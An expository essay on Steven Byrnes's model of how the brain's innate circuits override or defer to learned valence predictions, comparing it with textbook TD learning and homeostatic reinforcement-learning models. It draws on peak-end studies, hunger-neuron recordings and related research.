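The two designs don't always differ. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, received only one nonzero reward per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end, so the sum of future rewards equaled the next nonzero reward. The textbook description gives every earlier move a reward of 0, whereas Byrnes's description gives those moves no override. This matters for a switch because an override of 0 would replace whatever the predictor expected with 0. Language models rewarded only for the final answer are in the same position if there is no discounting, so their results with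 critics don't favor either design.

The switch can look short-sighted. Given a choice between this path and another with a single reward of +3, an agent using sums would compare 6 with 3 and take this path, while an agent using next overrides would compare 2 with 3 and take the other.

Byrnes replies that people account for future consequences by thinking about them. He imagines being offered a tasty jelly bean now, knowing that if he eats it, a monster will bite off his arm tomorrow. He'd refuse because thinking about tomorrow makes the plan seem bad immediately. This answer is reasonable for a person who knows about the monster, but less helpful for an animal that can't imagine tomorrow. It also doesn't explain how the brain combines the pleasant bean and the lost arm into one valence for the whole plan, whereas the textbook design adds them. Byrnes doesn't claim that either design must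 be right in principle. He expects the brain to use neither exactly, but something closer to the switch.

### Stubbed toes and cold water

His main evidence is that a stubbed toe sometimes hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but the longer pain doesn't strike him as twice as bad. Five minutes later, he wouldn't remember how long it had lasted. If the pain counts as −1 per second, summing it gives −20 and −40, while the next override is −1 in both cases.

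Discounting weakens this argument. With γ = 0.9 per second, the sums are about −8.8 and −9.9, so the longer pain is only 12% worse. But a critic that discounts this steeply gives an event a minute away less than 0.2% of its full weight. A simple sum therefore can't easily be insensitive to duration and still give distant events much weight.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested people's sensitivity to duration more carefully in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the temperature rose to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two (69%) chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain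 of the shorter one and more.

Students who felt more relief at the end were more likely to choose the long trial. They rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, and on average it fell by 2.65 points during the extra half minute. Of the 21 who reported a drop of at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose it. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

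Kahneman and colleagues explain such choices by the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an episode mostly by its worst (or best) moment and its last, and largely neglect its duration. They describe two other studies with similar results. Viewers' ratings of short films depended on the peak and the end but not on length, although one version of each film was three times as long as the other. Colonoscopy patients' ratings followed the same pattern, although the procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

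Later work has mostly supported the rule. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which doctors briefly left the colonoscope still at the end of some procedures. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered the whole of it as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration.

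The findings count against a simple undiscounted sum of pain, but they don't fit a literal next-override predictor either. Both cold-water trials begin the same way, so the next override is the same for both, and with such a predictor the students would have had no preference.

Byrnes's idea of lasting context fits better. If the thought "this is the long trial" is present throughout, every painful moment adjusts the same prediction. Suppose discomfort is 8.4 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 5.7, and that the prediction moves a tenth of the way toward the current discomfort each second. The prediction would end at about 8.4 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so the long trial would seem less bad. This rule gives recent moments more weight and largely ignores duration, but it doesn't give special weight to a peak in the middle. That is a problem for the model because,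 as Armitage notes, the meta-analysis found a stronger effect for the peak than for the end. Faster learning during intense moments might solve it, but that would be a further assumption.

The rule also has limits. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people's memories of a demanding mental task depended on the average level of discomfort as well as the peak and the end, but not on the total. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on judgments of well-being varied with the wording of the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which the peak and end predicted ratings made soon afterwards but lost influence between three and seven weeks later. It also describes surveys in three national samples in which people's ratings of a whole day followed its duration-weighted average mood and depended little on how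 the day ended.

Most of these studies measure how people judge an episode afterwards, while a critic predicts what is coming, and the two can differ. Seventeen of the students in the cold-water experiment correctly judged the long trial to be longer, which means many had the information and didn't use it. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that those who chose the long trial would have kept their hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. The choice of which trial to repeat suggests that these judgments guide later decisions, but it doesn't show that the brain uses a switch from moment to moment.

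### How each design can imitate the other

Behavior alone may not settle the matter, because Byrnes notes that either design can copy the other if the innate signal may depend on the learned prediction. To make a sum behave like a switch, let the reward be

r = R − V(s′)

Adding the next prediction V(s′) then gives a target of R. In the example with rewards of +2 and +4, the first reward would have to be 2 − 4 = −2, which makes the critic's target −2 + 4 = 2.

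To make a switch behave like a sum, let the override be

R = r + V(s′)

The first override would then be 2 + 4 = 6. This is possible in Byrnes's circuit because the innate part already receives the predictor's output.

Given a suitable reward function, either design can fit the results of any experiment that measures only choices. To tell them apart, an experimenter would therefore need to measure the innate signal separately and check whether it changes when the prediction changes. Byrnes doesn't think the difference between the designs matters much to his wider account of the brain.

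### Oscillation, drift and self-altering predictions

Readers of the post have questioned whether the loop would work as described. In defer-to-predictor mode, the error is zero if the predictor's output matches its output 0.3 seconds later. A constant output meets this condition, but so does any pattern that repeats every 0.3 seconds. A predictor that swung between 0 and 10 with that period would have no error, so nothing would correct it.

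Byrnes agrees that the error would be zero but doubts that the circuit would enter this state. The output depends on the context and the strength of the predictor's connections. If the context is constant, the output can swing only if the connection strengths change, which he expects to take seconds or longer. People also don't get goosebumps that come and go several times a second.

The reader who raised the problem replied that neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant, and constructed a case in which oscillation would be the best solution. In this case, the innate circuit repeatedly sets the value to 1 for 0.15 seconds, defers for 0.3 seconds, sets it to 0 for 0.15 seconds and defers for another 0.3 seconds. A predictor with no sense of time can do no better than a steady 0.5, while one that alternates between 1 and 0 every 0.15 seconds would match every override.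 Real overrides are unlikely to be this regular, so Byrnes's answer seems adequate for a predictor that learns slowly and has no internal clock.

But slow learning also lets errors build up when overrides are rare. If overrides take up one second a week, the innate circuit is correcting the predictor for about 0.0002% of the time. Between overrides, in an unchanging context, any output counts as correct, so the loop won't reverse a gradual drift in the connections. Suppose the output drifts upward by 0.5 between overrides, and each override removes a tenth of the error. The error grows until the correction matches the drift, at an error of 5. If each override removes half of the error instead, the error reaches only 1, so rare overrides need to have large effects.

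Byrnes argues that they can. Burns probably stood on the ladder for at least five or ten seconds after he became calm, and Byrnes would be less confident of a lasting cure if Burns had stepped off immediately. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, might also replay the experience ten more times over the next day, or during sleep. A synapse could also be marked for change immediately but not physically change until about 20 minutes later, which would let a single event have a large effect without making the circuit unstable. These suggestions are plausible, but they add replay and delayed change to a circuit that was appealing partly because it was simple.

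Another objection is that the output can affect which override comes next. An hour after a meal, the enzyme predictor might output only 1. The next override will probably be the 10 that comes with dinner. An override of 0 would come only if the body made too many enzymes in the meantime. The low output seems right for the body even though it isn't a forecast of the next override.

Byrnes answers by considering where learning would settle. Suppose the output in some constant context is 2, which is usually too much, so 90% of overrides are 0 and 10% are 10. Their average is 1, so the output falls. At 1.8, fewer overrides are 0 (85%), and the average is 1.5. At 1.7, 83% are 0, and the output stops changing because it equals the average of the overrides it helps to cause. Byrnes accepts that "prediction" usually means a forecast of something independent, and says his text needs to make this clearer.

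His example leaves out the change of context as dinner approaches. With no discounting, each rise in the output before dinner would gradually raise the output earlier in the afternoon. Override commands for the body to stop could limit this increase, as could pauses in learning when the animal starts thinking about food. Whether they would keep the output at a useful level depends on how often they happen, which isn't specified in the model.

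### From a switch to a weighted average

A simulation could test these replies, but Byrnes says he has only worked through the algorithm in his head, and he repeats this in the 2026 revision. He is optimistic that the circuit would behave roughly as he describes with suitable settings and perhaps some small changes. The reader who raised the enzyme objection hoped to build a working model, but nobody appears to have published one.

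Byrnes also doubts that the brain has a true two-way switch. He considers a weighted average with adjustable weights more realistic:

target = w × R + (1 − w) × P(now)

Here w is the weight of the innate value. A w of 1 is override mode and a w of 0 is defer-to-predictor mode. Equal weights at the first reward in the earlier example would give a target of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, between the switch's 2 and the sum's 6. An average would also let weak innate evidence adjust a prediction without replacing it. For example, a faint ache could lower the valence of a walk without changing the plan to finish it. The brain would still need a way to set w, just as the simpler circuit needs rules for when to override.

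## When the innate circuit overrules the prediction

In Byrnes's model, evolution fixed the rules by which innate circuits override the valence guess. The circuits can do so when other learned predictions indicate that something important is about to happen to the body, or when the circuits detect something important themselves.

### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch, which make up the Learning Subsystem, and parts that don't. Evolution supplies the Learning Subsystem's learning rules and general layout, but its billions or trillions of adjustable connections start at random values. Its outputs are useless to the animal at first, perhaps making it twitch, and improve only with experience. Byrnes estimates that this subsystem takes up more than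 90% of the human brain's volume. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum.

The Steering Subsystem is the remaining 10% or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its rules are specific, and Byrnes compares them to the part of a tax program that attaches a particular form whenever a company is in California. When an animal is cold, it gets goosebumps. When it is undernourished, the subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, slows growth and makes the animal less sensitive to pain. Some rules work without the Learning Subsystem. For example, mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

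The Steering Subsystem gets its name from the training signals it sends to the Learning Subsystem. A human and a squirrel can have broadly similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things. Roughly speaking, the human brainstem rewards high social status, while the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in the fall.

Byrnes also compares species by how much of the brain's volume is telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible behavior needs a large Learning Subsystem, though volume is a crude guide to what a structure does.

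Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems. This distinguishes his division from the similar triune brain theory, a discredited idea from the 1960s and 70s in which a mammal's "new brain" sits on top of a reptile's old one.

### One thought through the loop

Suppose a person thinks, "I'm going to eat this candy now." The thought comes from the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex. In reinforcement learning terms, it combines the actor with a learned model of the world. Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, so a thought can include a memory, a plan, a sight or a command to move. The senses limit which thoughts are possible. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar but can't normally believe it's happening.

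Hundreds or perhaps thousands of Thought Assessors then score the thought. Each is a short-term predictor for one signal from the Steering Subsystem. One predicts a sweet taste, another salivation, and another supplies the valence guess. Byrnes calls the full set of scores the scorecard. Most of its entries are visceral predictions, which are predictions of specific bodily events.

The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own senses, such as pain and hunger. A fixed calculation turns these inputs into bodily reactions, a training signal for each Thought Assessor, and the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought lasts long enough to move muscles and bring up further thoughts, and the person eats the candy. If the valence is negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another.

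Choosing between two plans therefore means thinking of one and then the other. Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left toward its cave when it sees a path on the right to a reef where it often feeds. For a fraction of a second, the thought of swimming to the reef replaces the thought of swimming to the cave. If the new thought has a higher valence, the fish turns toward the reef. If it has a lower valence, the old thought comes back and the fish keeps swimming toward the cave, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right.

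Byrnes argues that the brain can't hold both thoughts at once because each is a pattern across much of the cortex, and the two share many neurons. He cites Johnson and Redish (2007), whose recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats at a fork in a maze imagine one path and then the other. A reader asked why competing impulses don't have the same problem. Byrnes answered that small patches of cortex can start forming different thoughts in parallel, but one soon spreads and replaces the rest.

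He suspects this process evolved from something like the movement of bacteria. A bacterium swims straight for a while, then turns in a random direction, and it turns less often while its surroundings are improving. Valence affects thoughts similarly, since a plan continues while it seems to be going well.

### Why innate circuits need a scorecard

Innate circuits can't respond directly to candy, debt, friendship or golf, because these are all learned concepts. The scorecard solves this problem with fixed categories and learned scores. Everybody has a goosebumps predictor, for example, and although nobody has a debt predictor, the thought of a debt can cause goosebumps if experience has linked the two.

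A reader wondered how such a system could get started, since a newborn's meaningless scores can't help the Steering Subsystem produce useful training signals. Byrnes compares the Thought Assessors to teaching assistants who grade at random at first, and the Steering Subsystem to a professor who corrects them when they are far off. The innate circuits can do this from birth because they only need to identify the right answer afterward. After an electric shock, for example, a fixed circuit can signal that the animal should have frozen a moment earlier.

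The learned links can be arbitrary. Genes can't connect the thought of kittens shivering in the rain to crying, but if that thought has often come just before tears, the predictor for crying starts to respond to it. The person can then bring on tears by imagining the kittens.

The same problem explains why the brain processes its senses twice. Taste signals, for example, go to both the cortex and a nucleus in the brainstem. Byrnes disagrees with David Linden, whose book *The Accidental Mind* treats this duplication as clumsy design. Genes can't connect an escape reflex to the visual cortex, because they can't specify which of its neurons will learn to detect birds, or whether any will. But the cortex can learn things that evolution could not have built in, such as the smell of one particular tree.

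Another reader questioned the need for Thought Assessors, since the Thought Generator already receives the actual valence and could perhaps learn from that alone. Byrnes replied that the brain has to both estimate how good a plan is and find plans that score well. Learning helps with both tasks, but they need separate training signals. If the part that finds plans could also adjust the estimates, it would quickly learn to make every estimate infinitely high.

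This is a good argument for keeping the two kinds of training apart, but it doesn't show that every learner needs a critic. GRPO trains language models without one by comparing several finished answers to the same prompt. An animal needs a critic more because it can't repeat the same encounter with a predator and compare the results.

### From a mouthful of cake to a plan

Byrnes uses the example of eating prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, to explain how an innate drive becomes a plan. As he lifted his first forkful, his Thought Assessors predicted that it would be only mildly pleasant. He might have sincerely said that the cake would be delicious, but Thought Assessors learn from the Steering Subsystem's signals, not from a person's stated opinions. Then the taste reached his brainstem, and fixed circuits responded with salivation, hormones and a much higher valence.

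This override raised the valence guess for whatever was active in his cortex at that moment, including the concept of himself eating prinsesstårta. His brain had started with only a fixed response to certain tastes, but after the bite it also had a learned response to a concept he could think about anywhere.

Two years later, the concept is weakly active when he idly thinks about the cake, and more active when he considers how to get some or decides to order one. Idle thoughts often come just before plans, and plans just before eating, so TD learning gives each stage some of the value of the next. The valence might be +1 for the idle thought, +3 for a possible plan and +5 for a decision to call the bakery. Higher-valence thoughts tend to replace lower-valence ones, so he moves from daydreaming to ordering. The valence signal stays in defer-to-predictor mode throughout.

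A reader pointed out that vividly imagining the cake should activate the concept of cake more strongly than looking up a cash machine to get money for eggs, even though the errand is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that other signals in the cortex must distinguish real plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the valence predictor learns early in life to use those signals. Fantasies keep some value because they sometimes lead to plans. He doesn't say what the signals are. This is a significant gap because the explanation only works if realistic plans score higher than daydreams.

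### What can override the valence guess

Suppose Byrnes feels sick when he picks up the phone to order a cake for next week. The valence guess is still positive. But another Thought Assessor predicts eating, the innate circuits detect nausea, and a fixed rule turns this combination into a negative value. Ordering the cake feels slightly disgusting, although he knows he'll be well by the time it arrives. He may order it anyway if the valence guess is strong enough. He may also think of himself as someone who plans sensibly, and that thought gets a different scorecard.

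In this case, the innate circuit overrides the valence guess because of a visceral prediction. Byrnes gives a similar explanation for the behavior of salt-deprived rats, in which a prediction of tasting salt counts against a negative valence guess. He thinks visceral predictions affect rodents' decisions only when the predicted event is seconds away, but have at least some influence on humans' longer-term plans.

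The innate circuits can also override the valence guess when they directly detect something important, such as pain, a slithering snake or the smell of a potential mate. For example, a thirsty person may get water on the tongue while the valence guess is low. The hypothalamus monitors the body's need for water, and the brainstem receives signals from the tongue. A fixed circuit can combine this information and output a high valence. The override keeps the person drinking and raises the valence guess for similar situations.

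When someone is puzzling over a math problem, innate drives such as curiosity may play a part, but no innate circuit can detect whether a particular step is likely to work, so the actual valence is close to the valence guess. Byrnes told a reader that in defer-to-predictor mode, basically all the information that determines the next thought comes from the Learning Subsystem, even though the signal passes through the Steering Subsystem.

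Byrnes's weighted average covers the cases in between, with P as the valence guess and R as the innate circuits' own value. He identifies R with pleasure or displeasure, although he gave himself about a 30% chance of deciding within a year or two that this part of his account was importantly wrong. Suppose climbing the stairs to get a sweater is slightly unpleasant, with an R of −1, while P is +5. If the innate value has a weight w of 0.2, the actual valence is

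0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.8

so the person keeps climbing without enjoying it.

But this weight would be too high for a long plan. If the thought stays the same, the predictor's error is

wR + (1 − w)P − P = w(R − P)

so P keeps moving toward R until the two are equal. Suppose R is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Over the 100 time steps of the walk upstairs, a w of 0.2 would reduce P from +5 to about 0.7, while a w of 0.01 would leave it at about 4.5. The innate circuits therefore have to leave the valence guess almost alone when they have no relevant information.

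The same drift can explain why some thoughts lose their appeal. Byrnes notes that fondly remembering a massage becomes less motivating if a person does it too often. But during a real massage, R stays positive, so the person can happily keep thinking only about the massage.

### Separate modes and learned overrides

Innate circuits can overrule the prediction for one signal while deferring to it for another. For example, someone walking to a party on a freezing night may have goosebumps because innate circuits detect the cold, regardless of the goosebumps predictor's output. At the same time, the valence of going to the party can come almost entirely from the valence guess.

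An override can depend on learned predictions. Byrnes gives the example of laughter, which produces a positive valence override. In his account, an innate circuit triggers laughter in response to a certain combination of signals related to bodily arousal and calm, and thoughts and memories can produce those signals. A person lying alone in bed can therefore think of something funny, laugh and get a positive override. Byrnes thinks many social drives work similarly, so a thought suggesting high status can be pleasant in itself.

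An innate override can therefore be wrong because a learned prediction is wrong. Suppose a hungry animal sees plastic fruit and its taste predictor predicts a sweet taste. The innate circuits may output a high valence, which then trains the valence guess. The innate circuits get reliable information only when the animal bites the plastic. In Byrnes's model, the agent's predictions can thus affect some of the overrides that train the critic, whereas in the usual textbook design they can't affect the reward.

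### Where the circuits might be

Byrnes places most Thought Assessors in the extended striatum, which includes the caudate, the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. Most of this tissue would supply the valence guess or similar guesses for more specialized learning systems. A smaller portion, in parts of the amygdala, lateral septum and nucleus accumbens, would contain dozens to hundreds of visceral predictors for responses such as freezing in fear or releasing the stress hormone cortisol. The predictions go to the Steering Subsystem, and dopamine neurons carry the training signals back.

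This is specific enough to test. For example, the central amygdala should contain dozens of small groups of neurons with genetically determined connections. Each group should send signals to particular targets in the Steering Subsystem and receive its own training signal, often from the same place it sends signals to. One group might be linked to goosebumps in everybody, though the thoughts that activate it would differ from person to person.

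Byrnes cites some support for this. Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) found that two groups of amygdala neurons that become distinct in the embryo respond in very different circumstances and connect to different cells. Verharen and colleagues (2020) studied dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. These neurons supply five regions, and Byrnes expects to find visceral predictors in four of them. If a mouse freezes in terror without having predicted it, the freezing predictor needs an upward correction even though the experience is bad. He thinks the fifth region, at the tail of the striatum, needs another explanation.

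The evidence so far falls well short of showing dozens of separate loops. Two groups of neurons with different connections are consistent with the model, but also with many others. To support this model in particular, researchers would need to observe a training signal returning to each group from the circuit it influences.

Byrnes also leaves open whether the dopamine neurons carry the training value itself or a closely related signal such as the error. This makes little difference to his general model, but it matters for interpreting recordings. The error better matches the classic dopamine neurons, which don't react to a fully expected reward.

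He says he has no conclusive proof and some details still confuse him, but he feels strongly that the general picture is right. Since 2022 he has revised the proposed anatomy several times, deleted a discussion of dopamine and brain loops as mostly wrong, and dropped one piece of evidence after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him.

### Hunger neurons that respond before a meal

AgRP neurons, which are in the hypothalamus and promote eating, are part of an innate circuit. Recordings in mice show that their activity falls when a hungry mouse detects food, before its body has absorbed any. If these neurons only measured the body's energy supply, their activity should fall gradually as the animal digests a meal.

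Many of the recordings use fiber photometry. For *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice*, researchers injected a virus that made AgRP neurons produce a fluorescent calcium sensor. Three weeks later, they measured the neurons' activity through an implanted optical fiber. The activity dropped strongly and rapidly when they gave food to hungry mice. It rose when they cooled the cage floor from 30°C to 14°C within a minute, so a change in the surroundings can also increase the hunger signal quickly.

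*Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior*, a review, describes recordings in which Knight and colleagues found that the neurons respond well before eating starts, and that the response reflects how appealing and energy-rich the food is. The review attributes this mainly to smell and remembered sensory cues. If memory is involved, a learned prediction is influencing an innate circuit, as Byrnes's model requires. But an innate response to the smell of food could produce at least part of the effect.

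*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports recordings from individual cells, which changed their firing within minutes, and sometimes seconds, in response to feeding, licking and cues associated with food. In mice with unlimited food, the probable AgRP neurons also fired more in the afternoon than in the morning. Mice eat very little then, so more firing doesn't always make them eat.

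*Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* reports that AgRP activity falls briefly when an animal searching for food detects a cue such as its smell, and falls for longer when the animal is sated. Byrnes's circuit could produce this sequence by first following a prediction of food and later responding to signals from the digested meal. One test is to give the animal the cue without the calories. If the innate circuit corrects the prediction, AgRP activity should recover.

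AgRP neurons also respond quickly when researchers take food away. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* describes continuous recordings over several days in which AgRP activity rose before the mice had time to use much energy. The researchers suspect that part of the signal comes from neurons in the paraventricular hypothalamus. That region isn't thought to detect leptin, a hormone that reflects the body's fat stores, so it probably gets information about food in some other way. Byrnes would count the region as part of the Steering Subsystem, but the recordings don't show whether the prediction starts there or in the Learning Subsystem.

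The rapid drop is a problem for any model in which hunger makes food rewarding, because the hunger signal fades before the first bite. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers a solution. When researchers activated AgRP neurons before giving mice any food, the drive to eat continued after the neurons stopped firing. A single trial was enough to make the mice later overeat the food that had followed the activation. The Steering Subsystem could therefore use this lasting effect of hunger to override the valence guess during a meal.

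None of these studies tested Byrnes's model. They measured the activity of hunger neurons, whereas his claim about decisions concerns valence. A circuit that added or averaged its inputs could also respond to food before the animal eats it. A direct test would record the valence guess, the innate circuits' own value and the actual valence in the same animal. If there is a switch, the actual valence should match the valence guess while a hungry mouse approaches food, then jump to the innate value at the first bite.

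## Models in which bodily need changes learned value at once

Some models need no override because the brain combines a learned prediction with the body's current state each time it uses the prediction. A cue can then become attractive overnight, even though the animal has learned nothing new about the cue or what follows it.

### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives. Wanting, which he calls incentive salience, is the pull of the reward or of a cue for it. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may crave a drug while expecting little pleasure from it and wishing to stop. In Berridge's theory, repeated binges make dopamine-related circuits lastingly overreactive, which increases wanting without necessarily increasing liking.

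*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to two psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that the cue's effect depends on the body's state, just as the pleasure of the reward does. For example, thirst makes water more pleasant to an animal, and it should also make a cue for water more attractive.

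In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues separate learning from motivation with what they call a firewall. In their model, hunger changes how much an animal wants food but not the stored prediction, so the animal does not have to relearn it when the hunger passes. An earlier proposal by McClure, Daw and Montague lacked this separation because it treated wanting as the critic's stored value.

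### A factor for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues add a single number, κ (kappa), to the textbook value. If W is how much the animal wants what a cue predicts, then

W(s) = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward the animal has learned to expect, and γV(s′) is the usual discounted prediction of later reward. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and W equals the critic's ordinary value. Deprivation raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it towards 0. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt affects cues for salt but has little effect on cues for sugar.

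Because κ multiplies only the immediate reward, it should have the most effect on the last cue before a reward. The Michigan group trained rats on a sequence in which one cue was followed by a second cue and then sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and a drug raises κ from 1 to 2. The second cue's W doubles from 1 to 2, but the first cue's W stays at 0.9 because no reward immediately follows it.

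The researchers gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, waited a month, and recorded from the ventral pallidum, a structure that helps turn reward signals into action. Both the earlier doses and a fresh dose on the test day selectively increased firing to the second cue. A textbook critic would need new experience of the sugar to produce such a change. However, the rats did get sugar during these tests, so the design doesn't completely rule out new learning.

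Multiplying by κ fails for the salty tone because it can't change a value's sign. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* notes, in restating the model, that κ is never negative. If the tone's value is −5, a κ of 3 makes it −15, so the more the animal needs salt, the more it should avoid the tone.

Allowing a negative κ would create a different problem. Suppose an animal values three foods at 5, 3 and 1, and something then puts it off all three. Multiplying by −1 gives −5, −3 and −1, which makes its former favorite the most disgusting. Zhang and colleagues think the favorite would more often remain the best of a bad lot. For cases where a value changes sign, they therefore add the logarithm of κ:

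W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

If log κ is −6, the three foods have values of −1, −3 and −5, in the original order. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so a κ of 5 raises a cue's learned value from −1.3 to about +0.3.

This repair is awkward because the modeler has to choose between multiplying and adding according to whether the value changed sign, and the model should predict that change. Addition may also rank salt solutions in the wrong order. If a well-fed animal values weak, medium and strong salt water at −1, −3 and −5, adding 6 gives 5, 3 and 1. The weakest solution then has the highest value, although the strongest would give a salt-deprived animal more of what it needs.

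### Reward as a return to balance

The κ model doesn't explain why the body's state should change value in the way it does. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead. They treat its condition as a list of quantities such as glucose, water and temperature. Each quantity h has a set point h*, the level that suits the body best. Drive is the body's overall distance from its set points:

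D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The numbers n and m set the shape of the drive, and the theory fits behavior best when n is larger than m and both are above 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive of an animal that lacks only food equals the square of its food shortage.

| State of the body | Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
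|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units short of food | 1 unit of food | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 units short of food | 1 unit of food | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 unit short of food | 3 units of food | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 units short of both food and water | 1 unit of food | 35.4 | 29.7 | 5.7 |

Under this formula, the same mouthful is worth more to a hungrier animal, eating too much is punishing, and thirst makes food less rewarding. The formula also makes the animal risk-averse. For an animal 5 units short of food, a certain 2 units are worth 16, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 12 on average.

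Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that discounts the future and maximizes this reward also minimizes its discounted distance from the set points. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that recovers at once from a shortage of 5 gets 25. One that first lets the shortage grow to 8 gets −39 and then +64, which also adds up to 25, although it has come closer to starving. With discounting, the second animal's total is smaller because the +64 comes later.

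The theory also covers preparations for a disturbance. In one experiment, a distinctive cue came before animals' daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response because warming up early left them closer to their set point over the following day.

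A real animal can't wait for digestion before it learns from a meal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body, and calculates the reward from this estimate. They apply this to an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that received the water by mouth pecked more and more until their thirst was satisfied. Those that received it through a tube into the stomach never started pecking regularly, although the water was just as useful to them.

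Even the innate reward is therefore partly a prediction, and it can be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food. With the drive used above and a bonus of 3, a unit of food eaten at the set point has a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, so the animal goes on eating. A second unit takes it from 1 unit above the set point to 2, for a reward of −3 + 3 = 0. Such an animal ends up slightly overfed every time. (This describes overeating more than it explains it, since nothing in the theory determines the size of the bonus.)

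Later work has extended the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine responses to salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to what simulated agents eat over long periods.

But defining reward as drive reduction doesn't by itself make a learned value change at once. In the basic version of the theory, a single critic learns from past drive reductions, none of which occurred when the animal was short of salt. Keramati and Gutkin also outline a version that learns what an outcome supplies to the body and calculates the drive reduction afresh. Suppose drive is the squared distance from the set point, and a tone predicts a mouthful with 3 units of salt. If the animal is at its set point, the mouthful would raise the drive from 0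 to 9, a reward of −9. If the animal is 5 units short, it would lower the drive from 25 to 4, a reward of +21. The animal can calculate both rewards from the same learned prediction of 3 units.

### One prediction for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, get a similar result with only a small change to TD learning. Their agent has several critics. One predicts future food, another future water, another future salt. Each learns from the usual TD error, with only its own kind of reward counted as r. When the agent needs an overall value, it adds up the predictions V₁, V₂ and so on, each multiplied by a weight m that reflects the present need:

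V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose a tone comes before a mouthful of salty water, and the agent has learned predictions of 1 for salt and 0.2 for water. It has too much salt, so the salt weight is −1, and the water weight is 1. The value of the tone is

−1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.8

Then the body runs short of salt and the salt weight becomes +1:

1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2

Both predictions are unchanged because the agent had learned only how much salt to expect, not whether the salt is good or bad.

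If the weights never change, the total is exactly what a single TD critic would learn, so the reward bases agent has an advantage only when needs change. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it stores only 36 × 3 = 108 numbers. An alternative method, the successor representation, stores how often each square will follow each other square. It needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers and did about equally well. The successor representation can adapt to any new reward, though, while the reward bases agent can adapt only to new mixtures of the kinds of reward it already tracks.

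Millidge and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus calculates each weight as the difference between the set point and the present level. An animal could then value salt correctly the first time it ran short. But a healthy rat should be near its set point, which gives a weight near 0 and a tone worth about 0.2, yet such rats find very salty water disgusting. Perhaps laboratory food leaves them with slightly too much salt. The drive formula can explain the disgust without this assumption, because a large dose overshoots the set point even when the body starts in balance.

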